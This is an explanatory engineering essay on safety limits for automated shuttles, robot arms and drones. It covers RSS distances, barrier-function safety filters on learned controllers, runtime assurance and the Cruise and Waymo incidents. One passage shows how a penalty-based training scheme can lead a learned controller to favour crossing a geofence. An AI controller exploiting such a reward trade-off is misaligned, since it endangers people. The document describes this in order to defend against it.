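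Suppose the shuttle and the cyclist can each accelerate sideways at 1 m/s² for 0.5 s and then slow to a sideways stop at the same rate. Each could move 0.25 m towards the other, so with a buffer of 0.3 m the shuttle needs 0.8 m of clearance. If the cyclist is already drifting towards the shuttle at 0.5 m/s, the cyclist could move 0.88 m, and the shuttle needs 1.4 m. The shuttle therefore needs almost twice as much room beside a cyclist who wobbles as beside one who rides straight, and it should wait behind if there isn't enough room.

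Two vehicles that meet head-on in a narrow street both have to stop, so the gap between them must cover both stopping distances. If both are travelling at 40 km/h and have the shuttle's response time, acceleration and brakes, they need 48 m between them. RSS requires harder braking from whichever vehicle is on the wrong side of the road.

For pedestrians, RSS uses the same method with different parameters and priorities. Someone standing at the edge of a residential street might set off in any direction. With a delay of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², that person could cover 0.5 m, so the vehicle must be able to stay out of a circle of that radius. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a distance of roughly 15 m for a person running at 10 km/h, but the formula that gives 0.5 m for the standing person gives only about 5 m for the runner. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a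 red light, the vehicle may assume that the pedestrian will wait, but it must brake if the pedestrian walks out while there is still room to stop.

### People the sensors cannot see

A parked van can hide a person completely, so the shuttle has no position or speed to put into a formula. The safest rule is to pass the van only at a speed from which the shuttle could stop for someone who might emerge. Suppose there is a clearance $c$ of 2 m between the van and the shuttle's path, and that a person walking at $w$ = 1.5 m/s steps out just ahead of the bumper. The person reaches the shuttle's path after $c/w$ = 1.33 s. The shuttle takes $t + v/a$ to respond and stop, so it will be stationary in time if

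$$v \leq a\left(\frac{c}{w} - t\right) = 4\,(1.33 - 0.5) \approx 3.3\ \text{m/s}$$

or 12 km/h. The result changes a great deal with the clearance and with the assumed speed of the person. The table uses three speeds from IEEE's review: an average walk, the fastest walk in one laboratory study and the fastest jog in the same study.

| Clearance | Walking, 1.5 m/s | Fast walking, 1.8 m/s | Jogging, 4.0 m/s |
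|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.4 km/h | 0.8 km/h | no safe speed |
| 2 m | 12.0 km/h | 8.8 km/h | no safe speed |
| 3 m | 21.6 km/h | 16.8 km/h | 3.6 km/h |

At 1 m of clearance, the limit of 2.4 km/h (0.7 m/s) is close to the figure of under 1 m/s in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*. Moving 1 m further from the van raises the limit fivefold, so the shuttle should use any spare width before it slows down. If the shuttle slows and speeds up gently, at 1.5 m/s², passing one van at 12 km/h adds about 6 s to the journey, and passing twenty adds two minutes.

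RSS is more permissive than this rule. The 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues lets a vehicle assume that a hidden pedestrian will not suddenly step into its path, because planning for every possible hidden person would make normal driving impossible. Yet Mobileye promotes RSS with the example of an experienced driver whose caution helps when a pedestrian steps off the kerb from behind a parked van. RSS can accommodate both approaches because its limits on hidden road users depend on the place and on who has priority, but a vehicle that used the 2017 assumption everywhere would not have slowed for that pedestrian. Regulation 157 also leaves the question open, because its firm requirement to avoid pedestrians applies only at vehicle speeds up to 60 km/h and to people in plain view who cross at no more than 5 km/h.

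The shuttle's team could reasonably plan for a walking adult outside the hospital and accept that the shuttle can't fully protect a child who runs out. With 2 m of clearance, a child running at 4 m/s reaches the shuttle's path before braking begins, but the lower speed would still help because the impact would be at 12 km/h instead of 40.

### Cut-ins and blocked traffic

Critics of cautious values point out that other drivers fill long gaps. Suppose a car 5 m long moves into the middle of the shuttle's 16.4 m gap, leaving 5.7 m in front of the shuttle. To restore the full gap, the shuttle has to drop back by 10.7 m, which takes about 11 s if it drives 1 m/s slower than the car. This adds only about one second to the journey, but until the gap is restored, the shuttle would be too close if the car's driver braked hard.

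Under Regulation 157, when the gap to the vehicle ahead becomes too short, the system must restore it at the next opportunity without braking harshly, unless there is an emergency. Harsh braking would move the danger to the vehicles behind. The regulation also calls for strategies against string instability, in which each following vehicle amplifies the speed changes of the one in front until a small slowdown becomes a traffic jam.

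Long gaps also reduce how many vehicles a road can carry. If every vehicle were 5 m long and kept the shuttle's gap at 40 km/h, one lane would carry about 1,870 vehicles an hour. If every gap instead allowed for the vehicle in front stopping instantly, the figure would fall to about 1,370. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies the RSS distance to aircraft in urban air corridors, notes that the rule offers a formal safety assurance but doesn't guarantee its effect on traffic flow. Lost capacity is a weak reason to shorten the gap for one shuttle in ordinary traffic, but a much stronger one if most vehicles on a motorway follow the same rule.

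### Crashes that bold values accept

Some engineers would rather learn the values from real driving. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how traffic will move, infers braking limits and other RSS parameters from recorded trajectories, partly to reduce excessive caution. This is sensible for prediction but risky for setting a safety distance, because emergency braking is rare. If the hardest braking in the records was 5 m/s², the shuttle would follow at 11.8 m. If the car ahead then braked at 8 m/s², the shuttle could hit it at 22 km/h.

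Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also accept that some crashes will happen under RSS. Suppose a car on a motorway swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle that the car behind could not see until then. RSS lets the car behind assume that the one in front keeps a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. If that assumption is wrong and there is no room to swerve, the car behind crashes even though it followed every rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be clear who is responsible. They reply that no crashes would happen if everyone followed the rules, but many people in real traffic don't.

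The cut-in rule in Regulation 157 sets a similar limit numerically. A lane-keeping system travelling at 40 km/h must avoid hitting a car that cuts in at a steady 20 km/h if the gap is more than 4.5 m and the car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s. A vehicle that responds in 0.35 s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of that length to avoid a collision. When the gap is shorter, the regulation does not require the system to avoid one. Any fixed assumption allows some crashes, but writing it down lets regulators and the public argue about where the limit should be.

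### Wet roads and missed vehicles

The 16.4 m gap relies on the shuttle braking at 4 m/s². If a wet road allows the shuttle only 3 m/s² while the car ahead still manages 8 m/s², the required gap grows to 22.5 m. A shuttle that kept the dry-road gap could hit the car at up to 22 km/h. The shuttle's envelope already limits it to 35 km/h in heavier rain, but at that speed it still needs 18.4 m, more than at 40 km/h in the dry. It would be unwise to shorten the gap by assuming that the car ahead also brakes less hard in the wet, since that car may have better tyres.

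*VLM-CASE* (2026) builds road grip into the RSS formula by capping the vehicle's assumed braking at the friction coefficient times gravity. It also adds a margin for poor visibility:

$$\Delta = (d_0 + \tau v)(1-o)^{\alpha}$$

Here $o$ is a visibility score from 0 to 1, and the constants $d_0$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ set the size of the margin. With invented values of 2 m, 0.5 s and 0.5, a score of 0.75 adds 3.8 m to the shuttle's gap at 40 km/h. Because $\alpha$ is never more than 1, the margin grows quickly as soon as visibility starts to fall. The method uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to adapt to the surroundings. The model could misclassify ice as dry asphalt, so the shuttle's team should allow it only to lengthen the gap, just as a learned detector in the robot cell may only slow the arm.

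A margin of this kind allows for uncertainty in a car's position, but not for a car that the software has missed. The basic formula assumes that the software has detected the car and measured its speed correctly. IEEE states that the scope of IEEE 2846 also excludes perception and prediction errors. A wider gap can compensate for measurement errors. If the shuttle overestimates the distance to the car ahead by up to 1 m, it can add 1 m to the gap. If it measures the car's speed as 40 km/h when it is really 30, the formula overestimates the car's braking distance by 3.4 m. The software can't make this kind of correction for a missed car because it never calculates a gap for it.

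Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) make a related criticism in *EvoEye*, arguing that rules such as RSS suit particular conflict patterns and can miss failures that build up across perception, prediction, planning and control. They propose instead a learned monitor that predicts collisions from the messages between these parts. They tested it in simulation on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it recognised up to 37.8 percentage points more of the moments before a collision than the best competing monitor, with a median warning of 2.8 to 4.2 s.

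These figures measure how well the monitor predicts crashes, not whether a given following distance is long enough, so they don't show which braking value to assume. A 2.8 s warning would be valuable to the shuttle, which takes about 3.3 s to stop from 40 km/h and would lose most of its speed within the warning time. But the monitor is a trained network with false alarms and blind spots, so it makes more sense as an addition to the calculated gap than as a replacement.

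## Keeping a learned controller within the limits

To keep a learned controller to a calculated gap, engineers can penalise violations during training, write the limit into the model's instructions, or add a separate safety function that changes or blocks commands before they reach the motors and brakes. They can combine all three, but only the separate safety function can support a guarantee about an individual command.

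### Penalties, instructions and separate enforcement

A penalty discourages violations during training but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the example shuttle's training awards 1 point for each second saved and deducts 100 points for crossing the geofence. If a manoeuvre saves one second and crosses the line once in 200 attempts, the deduction averages 0.5 points per attempt, which is less than the 1 point gained, so training favours the manoeuvre. A deduction of 1,000 points would reverse that, but it might also teach the controller to avoid the hospital stop, which is only 6 m from the line. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls such penalties a soft objective, because the robot's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions still depends on how well the model generalises.

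Training on examples of safe behaviour has the same weakness. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The original model violated a safety constraint in 71.1% of 900 simulated episodes. After further training on 19,664 safe demonstrations, it still did so in 52.6% of episodes.

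If the model accepts written instructions, an operator can tell it to stay 1 m away from people. The instruction is easy to change and can cover hazards that no formula describes. But the model may not follow it, and no other component checks the output. A developer can report only how often the model complied in tests.

A separate safety function checks every command, however the controller produced it. It guarantees that the shuttle will stop before the line, provided that the position and speed readings are within their stated errors and the brakes deliver 4 m/s². When Wang and colleagues added a filter to the model trained on safe demonstrations, violations fell from 52.6% to 6.1% of episodes. With the same filter, the original model had violations in 22.7% of episodes, so safety training is worthwhile even with a filter.

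### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance lets a machine use a controller that nobody can fully verify, by surrounding it with simpler, verifiable parts. The basic arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, consists of a complex controller, a simple backup and a switch between them. For aircraft, the current reference is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). ASTM, a standards organisation, presents runtime assurance as an alternative to showing at the design stage that the complex software is safe.

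On the shuttle, the system might repeat these steps ten times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as accelerating at 2 m/s².
2. An input manager checks that the position and speed data are recent and plausible.
3. A safety monitor calculates where the shuttle would be at the next check if it carried out the command, and whether the backup could still stop it before the line from there.
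4. If the backup could, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise, it hands control to the backup, which ASTM calls the recovery function.

The monitor has to allow for the shuttle's movement before the next check. If a command accelerated the shuttle from 40 km/h at 2 m/s² for 0.1 s, the shuttle would travel 1.1 m and its stopping distance would grow from 21.0 to 21.7 m. The monitor should therefore reject that command once the shuttle is within 22.8 m of the line.

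The backup only has to brake at 4 m/s² in its lane, so engineers can verify it far more easily than a trained network. Whether braking is the right manoeuvre depends on the surroundings and is part of choosing a safe fallback. Like the fog warning, the switch needs a stricter condition for returning control to the network than for taking it away, so the team might require the vehicle to come to a full stop before the network resumes control.

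ASTM requires the runtime-assurance components to meet the assurance level that the aircraft's safety assessment sets. The complex function can then be off-the-shelf software or, as in one of the standard's appendices, a machine-learning autopilot. Developers can also update it after certification with fewer changes to the approval. These allowances apply only to hazards that the monitor covers. If the shuttle's monitor checks only the distance to the geofence, the learned controller can still hit a pedestrian well inside the geofence.

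### The control barrier function

A Simplex switch replaces the learned controller completely, even when a slight reduction in speed would be enough. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. It is a quantity $h$ that stays positive while the machine is safe and falls to zero at the edge of safety. For the shuttle approaching a fixed line at distance $d$, a suitable choice is the distance left over after stopping:

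$$h = d - vt - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 m from the line and 40 km/h, without the 2 m margin, $h$ = 30 − 5.6 − 15.4 = 9.0 m. The shuttle therefore has 9 m in hand. The filter lets this reserve shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what remains:

$$\dot h \geq -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the shuttle may use up the reserve. When $h$ reaches zero, the condition no longer allows it to fall, so the shuttle cannot cross the line. If $u$ is the shuttle's acceleration, with braking counted as negative, the condition becomes

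$$u \leq \frac{\alpha h - v}{t + v/a}$$

The filter outputs the permitted acceleration closest to the learned controller's command. In one dimension, it leaves a command below the limit unchanged and replaces a higher one with the limit. The table uses $\alpha$ = 2 per second and an assumed shuttle speed of 40 km/h at every distance.

| Distance to the line | Reserve $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration | Result if the controller asks for +1 m/s² |
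|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 9.0 m | +2.1 m/s² | +1.0 m/s² |
| 28 m | 7.0 m | +0.9 m/s² | +0.9 m/s² |
| 25 m | 4.0 m | −0.9 m/s² | −0.9 m/s² |
| 23 m | 2.0 m | −2.2 m/s² | −2.2 m/s² |
| 21 m | 0.0 m | −3.4 m/s² | −3.4 m/s² |

If the controller holds 40 km/h, the filter first acts at about 26.5 m. As long as $h$ starts positive, the filter never commands more than the guaranteed 4 m/s² of braking. The calculation assumes each command takes effect at once and reserves the 5.6 m of response distance for the delay in the real brakes.

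The choice of $\alpha$ affects how early and how hard the shuttle brakes. Hu and colleagues use a value of 10 for a robot arm, as does Agarwal (2026) in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*. With that value on the shuttle, the filter would not intervene until 22 m from the line and would then require more than 3 m/s² of braking within about 0.3 s, which could throw a standing passenger off balance. With $\alpha$ = 1, the filter would intervene from 32 m and never brake harder than about 2.6 m/s². The smaller value makes the ride more comfortable, but the filter interferes earlier with a controller that might have stopped the shuttle properly by itself.

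### Filters on robots driven by large models

A robot arm needs the same calculation in three dimensions, and it must also identify what to avoid. AEGIS, a system by Hu and colleagues, uses a vision-language model to name the object most likely to be in the way, a detector to find it in the image, and depth cameras to measure it. It then encloses that object and the robot's hand in separate ellipsoids and defines $h$ from the gap between them. The filter calculation itself takes only 0.356 ms per step.

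The filter was tested on 16 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, with an obstacle near the target or in the arm's path. Each task was run 50 times at each of two difficulty levels, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The filter reduced the share of episodes with collisions from 82.9% to 31.1% and raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Success rose because an unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the object it was supposed to pick up. In the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

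AEGIS guards only the hand, so the forearm can still hit something. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and any object it holds. It maps occupied space from depth-sensor data and solves Poisson's equation on the map to get a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in the free space between obstacles. The filter then applies the barrier condition at many points on the arm and the held object.

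Each update took 262 ms with a grid spacing of 1 cm throughout the workspace, which was too slow for moving obstacles. Using 3 cm for most of the space and 1 cm around the task cut the update time to 8.5 ms. The collision rate fell from 76.9% to 8.8% on a modified version of the same 1,600-episode test, but only to 23.3% without the points on held objects.

Wilkinson and colleagues also ran AEGIS under their own test rules. Its collision rate was 27.0%, three times that of their filter, but it completed 68.1% of tasks compared with 55.5%. The two completed about the same share of tasks without a collision. In tasks that varied the target object, the whole-arm filter lowered the success rate from 49.5% with no filter to 39.0%, partly because the model kept reaching for things the filter blocked it from touching.

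Moving hazards are harder to handle than stationary ones. Agarwal's filter guards the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks points in the camera image to follow the hazard. The simulation covered five kinds of hazard motion and a stationary hazard, with 624 episodes each. In tests on a real arm, a person carried the hazard across the arm's path. The arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and 3 of 16 with it, while completed placements fell from 13 to 11.

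The filter in Wang and colleagues' study, which is not a barrier function, predicts where the gripper and its load will be during the next few actions. It allows only the actions that come before the first one that would bring the gripper or load too close to an obstacle. If even the first action would do so, the arm retreats a short distance. The researchers tested the filter on a real arm that had been trained to move a carrot with nothing in the way, then added an obstacle. The arm finished the task without touching the obstacle in all 20 runs with the filter and in none of the 20 without it.

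| Simulated test | Episodes per arrangement | Episodes with a violation, without and with filter | Tasks completed, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1,600 | 82.9%, 31.1% | 57.8%, 67.5% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 1,600 | 76.9%, 8.8% | 49.1%, 55.5% |
| Agarwal, moving and stationary hazards | 3,744 | 65.6%, 27.3% | 62.9%, 61.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, safety-trained model | 900 | 52.6%, 6.1% | 25.3%, 25.6% (violation-free only) |

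The definition of a violation differs between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the filters. In the Agarwal row, for example, any disturbance of the hazard by more than 1 mm counts. But in every row the filter prevented more than half of the violations without much loss of task success. The tests put obstacles in the way on purpose, so their violation rates don't predict accident rates in a factory. Even so, violations in 6.1% of episodes are far from the one dangerous failure per million hours that performance level d allows.

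### The dependability cage

Runtime assurance can also guard a vehicle's perception software. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, April 2026) describes a car with two monitors. The function monitor compares the objects reported by separate trained models, but only within a zone around the car that depends on its speed, steering angle and braking distance. The anomaly monitor looks for scenes unlike the training data. When it finds one, the design calls for a switch to simpler software that groups lidar points and classifies each group by fixed rules about shape and size. An operator in a remote control centre can also intervene.

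The researchers fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with the monitors and drove it in a car park. In one test, they attached a picture of a car to a box on the road. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model did not classify it as a vehicle. The function monitor detected the conflict once the box entered the zone, and the car made an emergency stop. In the other test, a person lay on the road in front of the car. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, and the car again made an emergency stop.

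Aslam and colleagues then retrained the perception model on the recorded images and repeated the second scenario. The model now recognised the person, so the anomaly monitor raised no alarm and didn't stop the car. They present this as a success, and the monitor did stop wrongly flagging the person as unknown. But the person was still lying in the road, so the car's safety now depended on the ordinary driving software responding correctly to a pedestrian. Because the monitor reacts only to unfamiliar scenes, it can't replace a distance limit.

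The evaluation tested each monitor separately and did not test the switch to the rule-based software, the part closest to a Simplex backup. It showed that the monitors can trigger a stop on a real car, but it was qualitative, with no count of trials or false alarms, so it did not measure how reliably they do this.

### Wrong estimates and conflicting rules

A filter calculates $h$ from measurements, so the team has to subtract the largest expected error from the result, as it did for the geofence buffer. This works only if the error has a known bound.

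For a fixed line, conventional sensors can supply the position and speed. For obstacles, all four robot systems rely on trained networks or on a reconstruction of the scene from cameras and depth sensors. Hu and colleagues' proof assumes that the software has found the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid fully encloses it. They attribute most of the remaining collisions to cases where those assumptions failed. Agarwal's software guarded the wrong object in 6 of 624 episodes because the vision-language model gave the detector a plausible but incorrect name.

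Agarwal also measured how much the hazard estimate matters, in a test where the hazard moved 300 mm away. Collisions occurred in 30.3% of episodes when the filter kept using the hazard's first position and in 22.4% when it tracked the movement. The rate was still 18.4% when the filter had the hazard's exact shape and motion from the simulator, so better perception would not have prevented most of those collisions. The barrier calculation approximates how the arm's links move and ignores the hazard's movement between updates.

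Two rules that are each safe alone can also leave no permitted command when combined. Suppose a second filter limits the shuttle's braking to 2.5 m/s² because passengers are standing. When the shuttle is 21 m from the line at 40 km/h, the line filter requires at least 3.4 m/s², so no command satisfies both. With braking limited to 2.5 m/s², the shuttle needs 30.2 m to stop, so it is already too close at 30 m. The team has to build the braking limit into $h$ from the start or decide in advance which rule to relax.

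The software also needs a defined response for when it finds no permitted command. Agarwal's current version executes the learned model's original command and logs the event, which removes the protection when the situation is most difficult. That may be acceptable in a laboratory, but a shuttle should switch to its verified backup.

Even a correct intervention can cause the model to fail its task later. Hu and colleagues found that the filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high ones, and the model then failed to return to its task. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the share of episodes that avoided the hazard but did not finish the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% with a filter on the whole guarded part of the arm. Retraining the model on situations the filter creates would be a better remedy than loosening the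 filter, which an operator may be tempted to do.

### Hazards that geometry misses

A robot that hands someone a knife blade first may keep every required distance until the person takes hold of the knife. The danger comes from what the object is and how the person will grasp it. Engineers can express some rules about such dangers as geometry, for example that the blade must not point towards a person. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites earlier work by Brunke and colleagues that uses a barrier filter to enforce semantic constraints, which are rules based on what objects are. But someone still has to think of each rule and translate it.

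A more general approach is to train a filter that takes its constraint from a written sentence. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests this on 50 scenes per task. The filters reduced collisions, but they worked more reliably with the true state of the scene than with camera images. With images, collision rates remained high on one grasping task and one wiping task.

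Robot developers have also put the rules directly into the model's instructions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) calls such a set of rules a constitution and introduces a benchmark, ASIMOV, to test constitutions. Automatic rewriting raised one machine-generated constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a report on Google's robot models, the corresponding score is the share of yes-or-no safety judgements that match people's. At 80.6%, nearly one answer in five is still wrong by the benchmark's standard, and a correct answer doesn't show that a robot would act on it.

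Google's newer tests come closer to measuring what a robot does. Its Gemini Robotics ER 2 model plans a robot's task and calls other software to carry out the movements. The new ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain (Google DeepMind, 2026). According to the developer's own results in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the model outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. The developer also reports that the model stops a humanoid robot when someone approaches and resumes only when the area is clear.

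Timing is another reason not to rely on such a model for the proximity limit. Hansen and Xu report an average error of 0.96 s in a separate test of finding the moment when a critical event occurs in a video. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.5 m in that time, more than the separation distance in the example robot cell. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* treats semantic safeguards as one layer alongside physical and operational ones, and does not describe any single layer as a perfect barrier. In the knife example, the planning model could choose to offer the handle, while a separate safety function limits the arm's speed and force even if the model chooses wrongly.

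## Choosing a safe fallback

Engineers who set a limit also need to specify what the machine does when it reaches that limit. If the example shuttle runs into thick fog, it could slow down, take an easier street, request help from a remote operator, return to the depot, pull into a lay-by or stop where it is. These options differ in how much time they need and which equipment must still be working, and a bad choice can do more harm than the original problem. For example, stopping across the entrance to the ambulance yard protects the shuttle's passengers but delays the ambulances.

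### From slowing down to stopping at once

The table lists the options from mildest to strongest, starting from 40 km/h.

| Fallback | Suitable when | Time the shuttle needs | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce speed | A lower speed makes the stopping distance fit the detection range again | 1.9 s to reach 30 km/h gently | Brakes; a known detection range |
| Restrict the task | Only one street or manoeuvre is unsafe | Until the next junction | Everything the remaining route requires |
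| Ask a person | The shuttle can wait safely for the answer | Seconds to minutes | Data connection, cameras, a free operator |
| Leave the area | The problem is local and the way out is inside the envelope | Minutes | Full driving ability |
| Stop in a chosen place | The shuttle can still drive a short distance | 27 s to a lay-by 150 m away | Brakes, steering, positioning, sensors ahead and to the side |
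| Stop at once | Driving any further is more dangerous than standing still | 3.3 s and 21 m | Brakes |

The hardest choice is usually between the lay-by and an immediate stop. Driving to the lay-by takes about 24 s longer, and during that time the shuttle drives with whatever fault or bad weather triggered the fallback. If it stops in its lane instead, other vehicles may run into it until a recovery crew arrives, say 20 minutes later. Let $r_d$ be the risk per second of driving on, $r_s$ the risk per second of standing in the lane, and $T_d$ and $T_s$ the two times. If the lay-by itself is safe, driving there is better when

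$$r_d T_d < r_s T_s$$

With these times, the lay-by is the better choice unless driving on is more than about 50 times as dangerous per second as being stopped in the lane. A failing brake probably makes driving on that dangerous, but a dirty side camera probably doesn't. Nobody knows either risk precisely, so the ratio is only a rough guide. It also depends on the location, because being stopped in a junction or on a blind bend is much more dangerous than on a straight street.

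Any fallback that involves waiting needs a deadline and a next step. If the shuttle requests help from a remote operator while approaching the last lay-by before a long bridge, the reply must arrive before the shuttle passes the lay-by.

### Handing over to a driver

UN Regulation No. 157, the rules for automated lane keeping, sets out a timed sequence for a car with a driver on board:

1. The system issues a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, the request must come as soon as the system detects it.
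2. The system makes the warning more insistent no later than 4 s after the request.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, the movement that brings the car to its minimal risk condition. This may start no earlier than 10 s after the request.
4. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s².

The manoeuvre may start immediately if the car or the system has a severe failure. Otherwise, the system must keep driving competently after asking for help. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car covers 361 m in ten seconds and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s².

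Ten seconds is enough for a typical driver to take over, but some take longer. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of about 2.7 s, though many of those studies put drivers under time pressure. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s to take over after non-urgent requests. Some of the slow drivers may have seen no reason to hurry, but a system can't rely on a quick takeover.

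Engineers also shouldn't use reaction times from people who are already driving. In an accident analysis released by the robotaxi company Cruise (2024), the engineering consultancy Exponent cites 1.1 to 1.6 s for an expected hazard and 2 to 3 s for an unexpected one at night. Those drivers were watching the road with their hands on the wheel.

### Arms, drones and robots that fall

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of industrial machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on, so the motors can hold the machine in position.

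The arm in the example robot cell could use a category 1 stop when a worker comes too close. It would come to rest in 0.3 s along its planned path and then lose power. A category 0 stop is suitable when the controller that would brake the arm has a fault, but the arm may leave its path, and a gripper that needs power may drop its part. A category 2 stop lets work resume quickly once the worker steps back, provided a safety function checks that the arm stays still. If the arm has trapped a hand against the bench, any of these stops may leave the hand trapped, so workers also need a way to release the arm.

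Drones can hover, return or land. Hovering gives the pilot time but drains the battery, and without a position signal the drone drifts with the wind. Returning requires positioning, a clear route and enough charge. A drone that flies at 10 m/s needs 100 s to return from 1 km away in still air, but 200 s against a 5 m/s headwind. If the operator sets the return to start with 180 s of charge left, the drone comes down 100 m short in that headwind. Landing immediately takes the least charge but may put the drone down among people. Cutting the propulsion is the last resort and relies on the ground-risk buffer being empty.

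A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so a category 0 stop makes it fall. A rigid robot 1.7 m tall that loses power while leaning by 5° hits the floor in about 1.2 s, with its head moving at about 7 m/s. The example cell's separation distance of 1.15 m would leave a worker within reach of the fall. A better fallback is to crouch or sit down first and then cut the power, as in a category 1 stop. This requires working joints and balance software, and if either has failed, people are protected only by their distance from the robot.

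No published standard fills this gap yet. BSI explains that ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, excludes industrial robots that balance actively. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should cover them, but in June 2026 it was still a committee draft under review, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. A committee draft comes before the draft for public comment, so the requirements can still change considerably. Work on a European version began on 9 January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards institute. The ISO draft covers only industrial environments, so it wouldn't apply to a balancing robot that carries laundry through hospital corridors.

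### The Cruise car that moved again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel, and stopped 1.78 s after the impact. About 0.05 s later it began to move again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

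The second movement was a fallback. According to Exponent's analysis for Cruise, the software chose its response to a collision partly by where the impact occurred on the car, which it determined from the tracked object's position just before contact. The pedestrian was so low and so close that the lidar sensors used for this detected only her raised leg, and the software wrongly recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The software instead chose a milder response, an outermost lane stop, which meant pulling over out of traffic.

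The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the spot as a stopping place. Confusion about what the car had hit didn't affect the decision, because after a collision the software treated everything other than a vehicle or large object as a possible pedestrian. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car stopped because its wheels were turning at different rates, which the software treated as a loss of driving capability. That check took effect 5.8 s after the impact, and the car came to rest 3 s later. Without the check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

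Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that a minimal risk condition need not minimise risk in any objective sense, despite its name. He argues that after a collision a car should locate every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. He also recommends that the car wait briefly for remote assistance, even if it blocks traffic.

The wait would have been short, because Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within 5 s of the impact, when it was already pulling over, and one of them reported seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet. But the remote team also described the accident as a "minor collision", so its judgement wasn't fully reliable either. The safer default is for the car to stay still until someone confirms that nobody is underneath. If the default were to move unless an operator objected, the car would move when the operator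 was distracted or the connection was lost.

Cruise adopted the stationary response when it recalled 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the company said the updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October. Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in traffic may have encouraged the quick pull-over. That criticism had some basis, because stationary robotaxis can also endanger people, particularly if many stop together.

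### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Police had to direct traffic at junctions, and the city's Department of Emergency Management advised residents to stay at home.

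Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. As city officials urged people to keep the streets clear for emergency services, Waymo paused its service in the area, instructed its cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves.

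Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) instead emphasises that the outage also disrupted mobile networks, and that robotaxis are a hazard when they lose contact with remote staff. Both explanations could be true. Waymo's account doesn't mention lost connections. It also doesn't say how many cars stopped or for how long, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the 7,000 successful crossings.

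A simple model shows how a remote service that works well on normal days can collapse. Suppose a fleet has 300 vehicles and ten operators, who each need 30 s per request and so can together answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, each vehicle sends one request an hour, for a total of five a minute, and hardly any vehicles wait. During a power cut, each vehicle sends a request after every ten minutes of driving, which would make 30 requests a minute if all 300 were moving. The queue grows until only 200 vehicles are still driving, because they send 20 requests a minute, which matches the operators' capacity. The other 100 are stopped in the street, for about five minutes at a time.

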